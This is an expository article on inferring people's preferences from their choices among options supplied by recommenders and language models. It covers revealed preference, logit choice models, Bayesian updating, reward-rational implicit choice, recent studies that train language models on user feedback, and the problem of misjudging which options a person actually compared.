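# Inferring a person's preferences from their choices among machine-generated options

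## Choices, preferences and options supplied by a machine

Recommender systems, writing assistants and language models offer people options, record which ones they choose, and use those choices to estimate what they prefer. Economists have drawn the same kind of inference from purchases since the 1930s. Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for a place to stay near Lisbon for a week in June. It proposes a two-bedroom flat in the old town at 180 euros a night, and the person declines without giving a reason. The assistant then proposes a one-bedroom cottage on the coast at 150 euros.

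The assistant has learned less from the refusal than it might seem. The person may find 180 euros too much, dislike the old town, or like the flat well enough but expect a better option to follow. If the person acted on a preference at all, some other available action looked better to them than booking the flat. That action was not booking the cottage, which the assistant had not yet mentioned.

A preference here means a person's ranking of options, which may or may not show in what the person chooses or says. It always involves a comparison. Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that the remark "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" raises the question "Prefer it to what?" To interpret the refusal, an observer therefore needs to know the choice set, which is all the options the person could have taken on that occasion. In this case the set has two members,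 the flat and the outside option of taking none of the options shown. The outside option includes many possibilities, from searching another site to staying at home.

Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. If the person prefers a cottage to a flat, the cottage gets the larger number. Only the order of the numbers matters for ranking. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1.

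### Revealed preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead of relying on utility, which nobody can observe directly. Economists had already given up several assumptions about utility, including that it could be measured on a cardinal scale. Samuelson argued that the remaining assumptions were no better founded, because people can't know by introspection how ratios of marginal utilities behave any more than they can know how utility itself behaves. He wanted to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006).

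Border writes that if a person chooses x when y was available, it is reasonable to infer that the person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. A ranking inferred this way is called a revealed preference.

The principle has content only if some records of choices fit no ranking, and Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference excludes some records. Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer choice theory, that under the axiom someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. Suppose the assistant offers the flat, the cottage and a houseboat, and the person books the flat. On another occasion it offers only the flat and the cottage, and the person books the cottage. The first booking reveals a preference for the flat over the cottage, and the second reveals the opposite. Border uses this pattern, with letters in place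 of rentals, as an example of choices that no preference relation could produce.

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) considers a person who picks exactly one option from every possible menu. If those picks satisfy the weak axiom, some ranking exists that puts the chosen option at the top of each menu. No company's records come close to covering every possible menu, and with fewer menus the weak axiom may not guarantee a ranking. In another of Border's examples, a person picks x from the pair x and y, then y from the pair y and z, then z from the pair x and z. No pair occurs twice, so the person cannot violate the weak axiom, but the choices form a circle that no ranking fits. A stronger axiom, which follows chains of choices, rules out the circle. An assistant that always offered rentals in pairs could collect such a record without ever offering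 all three together.

A person can violate the axiom without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but who leaves when the friend next offers a choice between tea and cocaine. The visitor likes tea as much as before, but has learned something about the friend from the new menu, which changes what staying for tea would mean. A machine's menu can also change how a person sees the options. If the assistant's offers include a houseboat at 12 euros a night, a sensible person may begin to doubt the other listings.

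Most economists did not follow Samuelson in rejecting the idea of preference as a state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revealed preference theory is now used to derive preference rankings from observed choices and to test whether those choices fit any ranking.

### Why choice models leave room for noise

People who face the same options twice do not always choose the same way. Under the weak axiom a single reversal of this kind is enough to reject every strict ranking, which makes the axiom a poor tool for learning from thousands of hurried clicks. A choice model is more forgiving. It is a rule giving the probability of each choice, given the utilities and the choice set. The most widely used is the logit model:

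P(i from C) = exp(u_i) / sum over j in C of exp(u_j)

Here C is the choice set and u_i is the utility of option i in C. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over C makes the probabilities add up to one.

There are two accounts of where the noise comes from. The psychologists who first wrote down such models, Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959, treated choice itself as random. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on their work when he devised a practical version for economics, but in his version the person takes the best option and only the observer is uncertain. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) expresses this as U = V + ε, where V is the part of the utility U that the researcher can model from known facts such as price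 and location, and ε (epsilon) is everything else, which the researcher treats as random. The person who declined the flat may have known exactly why, perhaps because an uncle lives on that street, but the assistant doesn't know the reason and treats it as noise. If the ε terms are independent across options and all follow an extreme value distribution, the result is the logit formula, with V in place of u. McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that the formula implies this distribution.

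For example, if the outside option has a utility of 0, the flat 1 and the cottage 2, the exponentials of these utilities are 1, about 2.72 and about 7.39.

| Choice set | Flat | Cottage | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, outside option | 73% | – | 27% |
| Flat, cottage, outside option | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The person values the flat as much in the second row as in the first, but is a third as likely to take it. An acceptance rate therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing what else was on offer. In the first row, the person likes the flat better than the outside option but still turns it down about one time in four, so a single refusal is weak evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much that refusal should shift the assistant's estimate.

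Utilities in this formula carry more information than a plain ranking. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so one can set the outside option to 0. Stretching the scale changes the probabilities even though the order stays the same. With utilities of 0, 10 and 20, the person takes the cottage practically every time. The gap between two utilities thus measures how consistently the person chooses one option over the other.

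The model also makes the odds between two options independent of what else is in the choice set, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In both rows of the table, for example, the flat is 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as the outside option. In 1960 Gerard Debreu pointed out that this property gives wrong results when one option closely resembles another. If the assistant adds an identical second flat in the same building, also with a utility of 1, the formula cuts the cottage's share from 67% to 53% and gives the two flats 39% between them, where one flat had 24%. A duplicate flat in the old town would hardly attract a real traveller who wants the coast. More elaborate models, such as the nested logit, avoid this problem by grouping similar options together. The problem matters here because a language model can easily produce near-duplicates.

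### Three kinds of machine-generated option

A machine-generated option is any option a system shows a person, whether the system picked it from an existing stock or made it on the spot. Inference works differently for a single item from a stock, a ranked list and something newly made.

An item from a stock, such as the Lisbon flat, remains the same item from one offer to the next. The assistant can offer the flat to hundreds of people, or to one person again next year, and use their answers to estimate a utility for that particular flat. When the assistant offers the flat alone, the person is choosing only between the flat and the outside option. The other ten thousand rentals in the database are not in the choice set, because the person could not have taken them through the assistant on that occasion.

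A slate is a set of several options that a system shows together, from which a person may choose one. Each choice gives several comparisons. On the simplest reading, someone who books one of five rentals ranks it at least as high as each of the other four, but the booking doesn't show how they rank those four against each other. Benavoli and Azzimonti give online shopping as the typical case, where a shop may learn only which of several items a user clicks on, not the rest of the user's ranking.

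The order of a slate can also affect the choice. Rubinstein and Salant discuss people who choose from lists by taking the first satisfactory item. If the flat, the cottage and the houseboat are all satisfactory, such a person books the flat when it heads the list and the houseboat when the assistant reverses the list, though the options are the same. In another of their examples, someone receives the files of candidates A and B in an alphabetical pile and chooses A. An observer concludes that this person considers A the better candidate, but the person has ignored the contents of the files and likes whichever is on top. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that a model of choice should use the order wherever an observer can see it, and the order is always available to a system that ranks its own slates.

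When a system generates a new paragraph, image or piece of code, that option may never appear again, so no one can estimate its utility from repeated offers. The system has to learn how much the person values different attributes and use those values to assess new options, an approach that Benavoli and Azzimonti call learning from object preferences. They illustrate it with an imaginary resident, Alice, who compares pairs of room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. The task is to estimate her whole utility curve from her answers to 19 of the 120 possible pairs, then predict her answers to the rest. This is feasible because a room at 20 degrees feels much like a room at 21, so an answer about one temperature is evidence about nearby ones.

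Neighbours are much harder to define for text. Two replies may match in length, topic and tone but differ in one false sentence, and whether the system places them close together depends on the attributes it represents. The outside option also changes. A programmer who rejects a code completion usually writes the code by hand, so the rejection compares the completion with the effort the programmer expects to spend. Someone may also accept a completion and then rewrite half of it, which fits neither of the two answers the logit model allows. The basic statistical approach still applies, however. Benavoli and Azzimonti observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs, uses preference models similar to those for objects such as Alice's temperatures.

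### Three senses of preference

In ordinary use, "what the person prefers" can mean what the person chooses, what they report preferring, or what they would endorse on reflection. The traveller might book a flat above a nightclub while scrolling at midnight, then put quiet first in a survey the next morning. After reading the reviews and thinking calmly about the week ahead, the same traveller would have chosen to visit a sister in Porto instead of booking either the flat or the quiet cottage.

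Rubinstein and Salant describe the standard economic approach as assuming that the ranking behind a person's choices is identical to the person's mental preferences, the attitudes that reflect their well-being. They see no reason to assume this in advance. Their extreme example is a person who knows what would make them happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that would make them least happy. These choices satisfy every consistency axiom, so an observer could derive a coherent ranking from them, but it would be the reverse of the person's mental preferences. Border puts the burden of proof on those who deny that preferences guide choice, but concedes that people can want things that give them no pleasure, so giving them what they want may not make them better off.

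A stated preference is the ranking a person reports when asked, in ratings, surveys or their own words. People can report preferences that they could never show by choosing. For example, they prefer some lottery outcomes to others, although nobody gets to choose the outcome of a lottery. Philosophers disagree about what a report is. Some treat it as behaviour, like a click, while others treat it as testimony about a mind that only that person can observe. How often reports and choices differ is an empirical question.

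The Stanford Encyclopedia takes its definition of endorsement on reflection from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A person's "ideally considered" preferences are those the person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Many would say this sense of preference should guide an assistant. It is also the hardest to measure, since there is no easy way to work out ideally considered preferences from someone's actual preferences and circumstances.

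### Who sets the menu

Classical choice theory starts from two observations, the set of options a person faced and the option they chose. Neither shows why the person faced that set and not another. This does little harm in the cases the theory usually covers. McFadden's early applications concerned urban travel, and a city does not lay out its bus routes to suit one commuter's tastes. Rubinstein and Salant give restaurant menus and sales brochures as examples of lists, and describe such lists as the product of an "exogenous mechanism", one that operates independently of the person choosing.

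Inferring utilities from choice frequencies requires assuming that the options do not depend on the chooser's preferences. The logit formula holds only if the unobserved part of utility, ε, has the same distribution whichever choice set the person faces, and a system that selects options by guessing a person's unrecorded tastes breaks that condition. If an assistant shows coastal cottages only to people who have mentioned the sea, the high acceptance rate it records for cottages does not show how often other people would accept them. The weak axiom can still be applied when options depend on preferences, because who drew up the menus does not affect whether two choices contradict each other.

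In the Lisbon case, the options depend on the person's earlier choices from the second proposal onward. The assistant offered a cheaper place on the coast because the person had turned down a more expensive one in town, so the refusal it was trying to interpret had already determined the next choice set. The dependence is stronger with a writing assistant, which may compose the sentence it offers specifically for that one reader.

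## What an acceptance or a rejection tells the system

Suppose the travel assistant now offers the person looking for a place near Lisbon a quiet cabin in the hills. Some travellers want quiet and others want to be in the centre, and the assistant doesn't know which this person wants. Whether the person books the cabin or takes the outside option, the assistant can learn from the choice using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

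### Updating on one answer

The assistant starts from a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the answer. Here the prior is one half each for "wants quiet" and "wants the centre". Each hypothesis also needs utilities to predict what the person will do. Say the cabin is worth 2 to a person who wants quiet and −1 to one who wants the centre, and the outside option is worth 0 to both.

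The logit model turns these utilities into the probability of each answer. A person who wants quiet accepts with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), which is 0.88. A person who wants the centre accepts with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + 1), which is 0.27. The corresponding probabilities of a rejection are 0.12 and 0.73. The assistant multiplies each prior by the probability of the answer it saw, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The revised probabilities are the posterior:

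P(wants quiet, after acceptance) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

P(wants quiet, after rejection) = (0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 0.14

The rejection moves the estimate further than the acceptance. People who want quiet rarely refuse this cabin, so a refusal is about six times as likely to come from someone who wants the centre. An acceptance is only about three times as likely to come from someone who wants quiet, because people who want the centre book the cabin about one time in four.

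Now suppose the cabin has such a good view that it is worth 2 to people who want quiet and 1.5 to people who want the centre. The two groups accept with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.82, so an acceptance raises the probability that the customer wants quiet only from 0.50 to 0.52. A rejection would lower it to 0.40, but would happen only about 15% of the time. An assistant that offers only options everybody likes can therefore have a very high acceptance rate and still learn almost nothing about how one customer's preferences differ from another's.

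The posterior after one answer serves as the prior for the next. If the person accepts the original cabin in May and refuses it in June, the probability of "wants quiet" ends at 0.35, and it would be the same if the refusal came first. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent given the person's tastes. Two refusals a minute apart from someone in a bad mood are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, and an assistant that counts them separately will become too confident.

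Practical systems consider far more than two hypotheses. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so that the prior covers every smooth utility curve and the posterior shows where the estimate is still uncertain. Exact calculation is often impossible at that scale, and many systems keep only the utility function that best fits the record. This discards the uncertainty, so in the cabin example a system would reduce posteriors of 0.52 and 0.99 to the same conclusion, "wants quiet".

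### Reward-rational implicit choice

Booking a cabin is plainly a choice, but people also react to machines by rewriting a sentence, pressing a stop button or complaining. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices too. Their framework comes from robotics, where the usual word for utility is reward. It assumes that a person picks a reaction from the set of reactions they could have given, and tends to pick one that leads to high reward:

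P(c from C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / sum over c' in C of exp(β · r(ψ(c')))

Here c is the reaction, C is the set of possible reactions and r is the reward function the system is learning. The grounding function ψ (psi) translates each reaction into something the machine could do, because a complaint has no reward in itself. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. To learn from a reaction, the system multiplies each candidate reward function's prior by the probability of the reaction under that function, as the travel assistant did. The cabin example is the special case with two possible reactions and β equal to 1.

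The framework needs a grounding function to interpret choices such as pressing a stop button, where the alternative is to do nothing. Jeon and colleagues ground "stop" as everything the robot had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and "do nothing" as the robot's whole intended course. The system can then infer that the person prefers the interrupted course to the full one. The same reasoning applies when someone stops a chatbot halfway through a long answer.

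The value of β determines how much the assistant learns from each answer. With the original cabin and a prior of one half, the results are:

| β | Accepts if wants quiet | Accepts if wants the centre | "Wants quiet" after acceptance | "Wants quiet" after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.003 |

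At β = 0 the person answers at random, so the assistant learns nothing. At β = 3 one refusal almost rules out a taste for quiet. If the person had tapped the wrong button, the assistant would need several later acceptances to recover. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes the strict rule of revealed preference, that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. They imagine a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula describes the one that adds the fewest further assumptions (the one with the highest entropy). A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

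The set C is often a guess, since nobody gives the person a list of possible reactions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. This can happen even in a shop. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a buyer who may have noticed only one of two packs of peanuts.

### What choices leave unsettled

In the formula, β only multiplies reward, so utilities of 2 and −1 with a β of 1 give the same acceptance probabilities as utilities of 4 and −2 with a β of 0.5. Two travellers might each book the cabin 73% of the time, one because it is worth 1 to them and their β is 1, the other because it is worth 2 to them but they choose more carelessly, with a β of 0.5. The assistant could not distinguish them by their bookings, however many it observed.

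An assistant can get round this by setting β to 1 for everyone, which measures each person's utilities in units of that person's own noise. This does no harm when the assistant ranks options for one traveller. But when a company adds up utilities across customers, people who choose carefully count for more than people who choose in a hurry, whether or not they care more. Noise can arise even when someone pays full attention. Benavoli and Azzimonti also model people who cannot tell apart two options of nearly equal utility, and who may choose between two similar cabins at random.

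A rejection also doesn't reveal why the person rejected the option. Suppose the assistant starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the person would like the cabin (utility 2), dislikes the location (−1), or finds the price too high (−1). One rejection lowers the probability of the first to 8% and raises the other two to 46% each. Ten more rejections of the same cabin would nearly eliminate the first hypothesis but leave the other two equally likely, because they predict the same answers. Offering a cheaper cabin in the same place would distinguish them, which is one reason to choose options for the information they provide. If every quiet listing in the database is also cheap, no record of bookings can show whether the person is attracted by the quiet or the price.

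The person can settle the matter by giving a reason. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a reason helps when an answer contains an error. They took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model plant one mistake in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the damaged answers with different amounts of simulated user feedback. The table gives the share of planted mistakes the models fixed.

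| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare rejection produced about a third as much improvement as a full correction. It probably helps less in matters of taste. A model told that its answer is wrong can look for the mistake, but a person may reject a cabin that has nothing wrong with it.

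Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected feedback from real conversations and used a model to identify which of it should apply to every user who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback did. The rest was personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They discarded the personal feedback because they wanted to improve answers for everybody, but a system that models one person's preferences needs it.

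### Acceptances, edits, retries, complaints and silence

Jeon and colleagues' approach is to ask what else the person could have done. Applied to an AI assistant, it suggests the following readings:

| Signal | What the person could have done instead | What the signal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Taken none of the options | The option is worth at least as much as the outside option |
| Edit | Left the text alone | The edited text is worth more than the original |
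| Retry | Kept the reply or given up | Another attempt seems worth the wait |
| Complaint | Approved or said nothing | The reply is worse than the person expected |
| Silence | Reacted in any other way | Little, unless this person usually reacts |

An edit is usually more informative than an acceptance, because it produces a second option that the person likes better. How much more informative it is depends on which options the system assumes the person was choosing from. Someone may correct the price in a drafted email but leave a clumsy closing sentence. If the system compares only the edited email with the original, it learns only about the price. If it assumes that the person chose the best of all possible edits, it also concludes that they like the clumsy sentence. The narrower comparison is safer, because editing takes effort and people may leave sentences they don't like. Wang, Lizhanhao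 and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, mention two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, that turn a user's edits into a written description of what the user likes and add it to later prompts.

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a machine according to how well it did compared with what they expected. They therefore treat a punishment, such as a thumbs-down, as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Under this model, a person who values the cabin at 2 but expected an offer worth 3 would give it a thumbs-down 73% of the time. A system that took every thumbs-down to mean "worse than nothing" would stop showing a cabin that this person would have been happy to book.

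The kind of reaction a user chooses can also be evidence. A user who leaves without comment instead of asking for a retry may have decided that another attempt would be no better. Jeon and colleagues call choosing one kind of feedback over another a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

Politeness makes approval hard to recognise. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small language model to read users' reactions and decide whether they approved of the result. An early version gave its top score to a user who wrote "Thank you so much for trying!" and then left to look elsewhere. The final version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and learns nothing from thanks for effort, silence or a change of subject. On 2,622 recorded reactions from simulated shoppers, this reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as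 success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%. Even a much larger model, which wrote some of the training examples, misread half of its own sarcastic and politely unhappy messages as approval.

Even a correct reading of thanks can mislead if the person cannot see whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. In the retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an 89% chance of success after approval. But the small models in the test completed fewer than one in five retail tasks, and if the success rate is one in ten, the chance of success after approval is only 48%. In the airline tasks, the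 reader found approval after only 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval was evidence that the assistant had failed. Some of those tasks require the assistant to refuse a request, which may explain the pattern.

### Training language models on users' reactions

Several studies from 2026 not only interpret people's reactions but also use them to change a model's later behaviour. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the model itself to interpret the user's next message. The model assigns a probability to each word fragment of its reply, then does so again with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. Training makes a fragment more likely if the follow-up raised its probability and less likely if the follow-up lowered it. When someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects, training penalises the extra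 words. If the follow-up is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probabilities hardly move and training barely changes the model.

The researchers trained the models on about 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models, selected because users had shown how they felt about the replies. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judging model prefers a model's replies to those of a reference system. Its score on difficult mathematics and code questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the difficult questions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of conversations instead, its score on the difficult questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

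Counting every logged reply as accepted can make a model worse. As a check in the same study, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the replies in the selected conversations, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations, and some of the replies came from weaker models. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users can encourage misleading or unsafe answers, and that their method cannot distinguish this from useful correction.

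One message can contain several kinds of feedback. SLIFT, a method introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separates them before training by labelling each part of the message according to its relation to the original task. A "Fix" identifies something every valid answer needs, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" favours some valid answers over others, as a request for a kitchen analogy does. A "Null" gives no reliable direction for improvement. One part of the model learns the Fixes as default behaviour, while another, trained on the Specs, determines whether each new answer needs refinement. The difference between a Fix and a Spec resembles the difference between rejecting an option because it contains an error and rejecting it as a matter of taste.

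Li and colleagues tested the method on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered the starting score to 47.81 with the same logs. With a larger model, Ministral3-14B, training both parts of the feedback into default behaviour lowered the score from 53.22 to 51.05, close to the 51.42 the model reached when the researchers discarded the Specs. A preference that holds for one request can therefore do harm when a model applies it to every request.

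The gains were smaller with real users. Li and colleagues call feedback fully usable if it is relevant, identifies a problem, and is specific enough to act on. By that standard, 97.0% of the MemoryBench tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. After Ministral3-14B was trained on the real conversations, a judging model preferred its replies to the logged ones only about one percentage point more often. Results from simulated users probably overstate what a deployed assistant could learn from the same number of messages.

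All these methods can misread a single request. "Make it shorter" may reflect a lasting taste for brevity or a train leaving in two minutes. Wang and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many conversations with the same person. For each conversation, their method UPSHIFT records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, during its first reply and again during a reply after feedback. It takes the difference between the two and averages these differences across conversations:

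v = (1/S) × sum over sessions s of (h_s,after − h_s,before)

Here S is the number of conversations and h is the activation vector for a reply. Changes specific to one topic should largely cancel out, while changes the person repeatedly asks for should remain. When the person asks something new, the system adds a small multiple of v to the activations, without retraining the model.

To test the method, the researchers built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and gave each of them 60 conversations with the assistant. A judging model that knew the user's profile compared replies on new topics. The best setting raised the average Elo rating from 1364.0 to 1605.2 for Qwen3-8B, and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 for Qwen3-32B. Elo, the rating system used in chess, is a logit model on a different scale, and a 241-point lead corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. When v was reversed,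 the judging model chose the replies much less often.

A control using other users' directions suggests that the personal part of the gain is smaller. For five of the simulated users, the user's own direction beat other users' directions by 32 to 72 points on Qwen3-8B, which means it won 55% to 60% of comparisons. If the ratings in the two tests are comparable, most of the gain came from changes that nearly all the users wanted. Such changes are useful for improving an assistant, but they provide little information about how one person differs from another.

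Kongsilp's experiments show that a model that keeps learning from reactions for weeks can lose its early gains. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and each night trained on the attempts that a judge had approved. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work with the user's comments in view, its score peaked at about 52 and was back near its starting level after two weeks. Over a year, the average fell to 5.

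Kongsilp then used a separate reader of users' reactions to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The users were simulated shoppers who were sometimes polite about failure. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the reader had misclassified between one and three polite give-ups as successes. With the final, stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model whose judge had access to the outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

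Across 97 two-week runs, those in which a larger share of the approved attempts were failures tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison, because every run began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that relied on a reader of reactions learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. The models were very small, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase, so larger models with subtler tasks may be less fragile.

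On τ²-bench, 80% of the conversations that the strict reader approved were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The reader had understood the customers correctly, but they could not check the results. After 30 days of learning from the approved conversations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Learning only from true successes also lowered the score, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those successes came from the airline tasks and the model grew worse at the others.

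## Which options the person really compared

The calculation with the cabin assumed that the traveller saw the proposal and turned it down. But if the assistant sends the proposal as a notification and no booking follows, the assistant's records look the same whether the traveller read it and decided against the cabin or never opened it.

The options a system shows may differ from the ones the person notices and weighs, which marketing researchers call the consideration set. Both may differ from the options the system includes in its choice model, which are the ones it assumes the person weighed. An overlooked option still belongs to the choice set because the person could have chosen it, but the logit formula describes the person's behaviour only if it covers the options they actually weighed.

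### Options that go unnoticed

Say the person looks at a proposal half the time, whatever their tastes. Someone who wants quiet then books the cabin with probability 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, and someone who wants the centre books it with probability 0.13. The probabilities of no booking are 0.56 and 0.87, so with a prior of one half:

P(wants quiet, after no booking) = (0.5 × 0.56) / (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.87) = 0.39

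An assistant that treated the silence as a refusal would put the probability of "wants quiet" at 14%. Repeated proposals would make it far too confident. After three proposals and no booking, its estimate would be 0.4%, when the correct figure is 21%. A booking still raises the probability to 77%, as before, because nobody books a cabin without looking at it. Inattention therefore weakens the evidence from rejections but not from acceptances.

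*Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) describes the consideration set, the options a person actually considers, as a trade-off between the benefit of choosing from more options and the effort of evaluating them, so the set shrinks as evaluation takes more effort. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) cites research showing that shopping agents reduce the number of alternatives people consider, and that the order of a list concentrates attention near the top. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) notes that platforms also influence what shoppers consider through filters and sponsored placement. It cites a field experiment in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search. A system that shows more options to get more comparisons may therefore end up with fewer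 choices to learn from.

The figure of 0.39 depends on attention being unrelated to taste, which is doubtful if the notification mentions "a quiet cabin in the hills". If people who want quiet open it 80% of the time and people who want the centre open it 20% of the time, the absence of a booking lowers the probability that the person wants quiet to 0.24, and a booking raises it to 0.93. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a subtler link, in which options bring other options to mind and the person follows up only the most promising. Two people who rank the same option first can then choose it at different rates, because how they rank the other options affects whether they think of it.

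### When the system assumes the wrong options

A robot can badly misjudge a person's preferences if it is wrong about which options they compared. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack that contains more peanuts. A buyer notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the buyer weighed both packs concludes that this person likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

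Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification and divide it into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. A means the person's set and the system's set both contain the best option, and B means only the system's set does. The number shows whether the system's set is part of the person's set (1), contains all of it and more (2), or only partly overlaps with it (3). B1 is impossible, since part of the person's set cannot contain an option the person lacks. The classes leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the system's set, because that choice would show that the system's assumption was wrong.

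To compare the classes, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes through four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each route starts in the top left corner and ends when it reaches a goal in the bottom right or after 35 steps. The robot knows how much the goal is worth, but has to infer how the person values avoiding lava and saving time. The person demonstrates the best route in their own set of routes. The robot then updates its beliefs twice, once with the person's real set and once with a wrong one, and plans a route from each result. Regret is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong set, measured by the person's true preferences. The researchers randomly generated 24 cases for each class.

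| Class | Sets containing the best option | System's set | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Part of the person's | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Includes the person's and more | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Overlaps with the person's | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | System's only | Includes the person's and more | Usually too low | 0.228 |
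| B3 | System's only | Overlaps with the person's | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to the quality of the robot's route. Negative regret means the wrong set happened to lead to a better route than the right one.

A1 and A2 cancel because each A1 case has a mirror image in A2. The person demonstrates the same route, the best one, with either set, so swapping the sets turns the correct belief into the mistaken one and reverses the sign of the regret. When each pair of sets is as likely as its mirror image, the average regret is zero. A real company can't rely on this. For example, a shop that assumes every customer reads the whole page always makes its set too large, so it has no A1 errors to balance the others.

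B3 does worst because the person's choice can be the worst option in the system's set. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the one with slightly less. Every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, so the robot concludes that the person wants long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. In B2, the system's set includes everything the person considered, so if the person considered at least two options, the choice beats at least one of them. The peanut buyer falls into B2 but noticed only one pack, so the robot's conclusions were still backwards.

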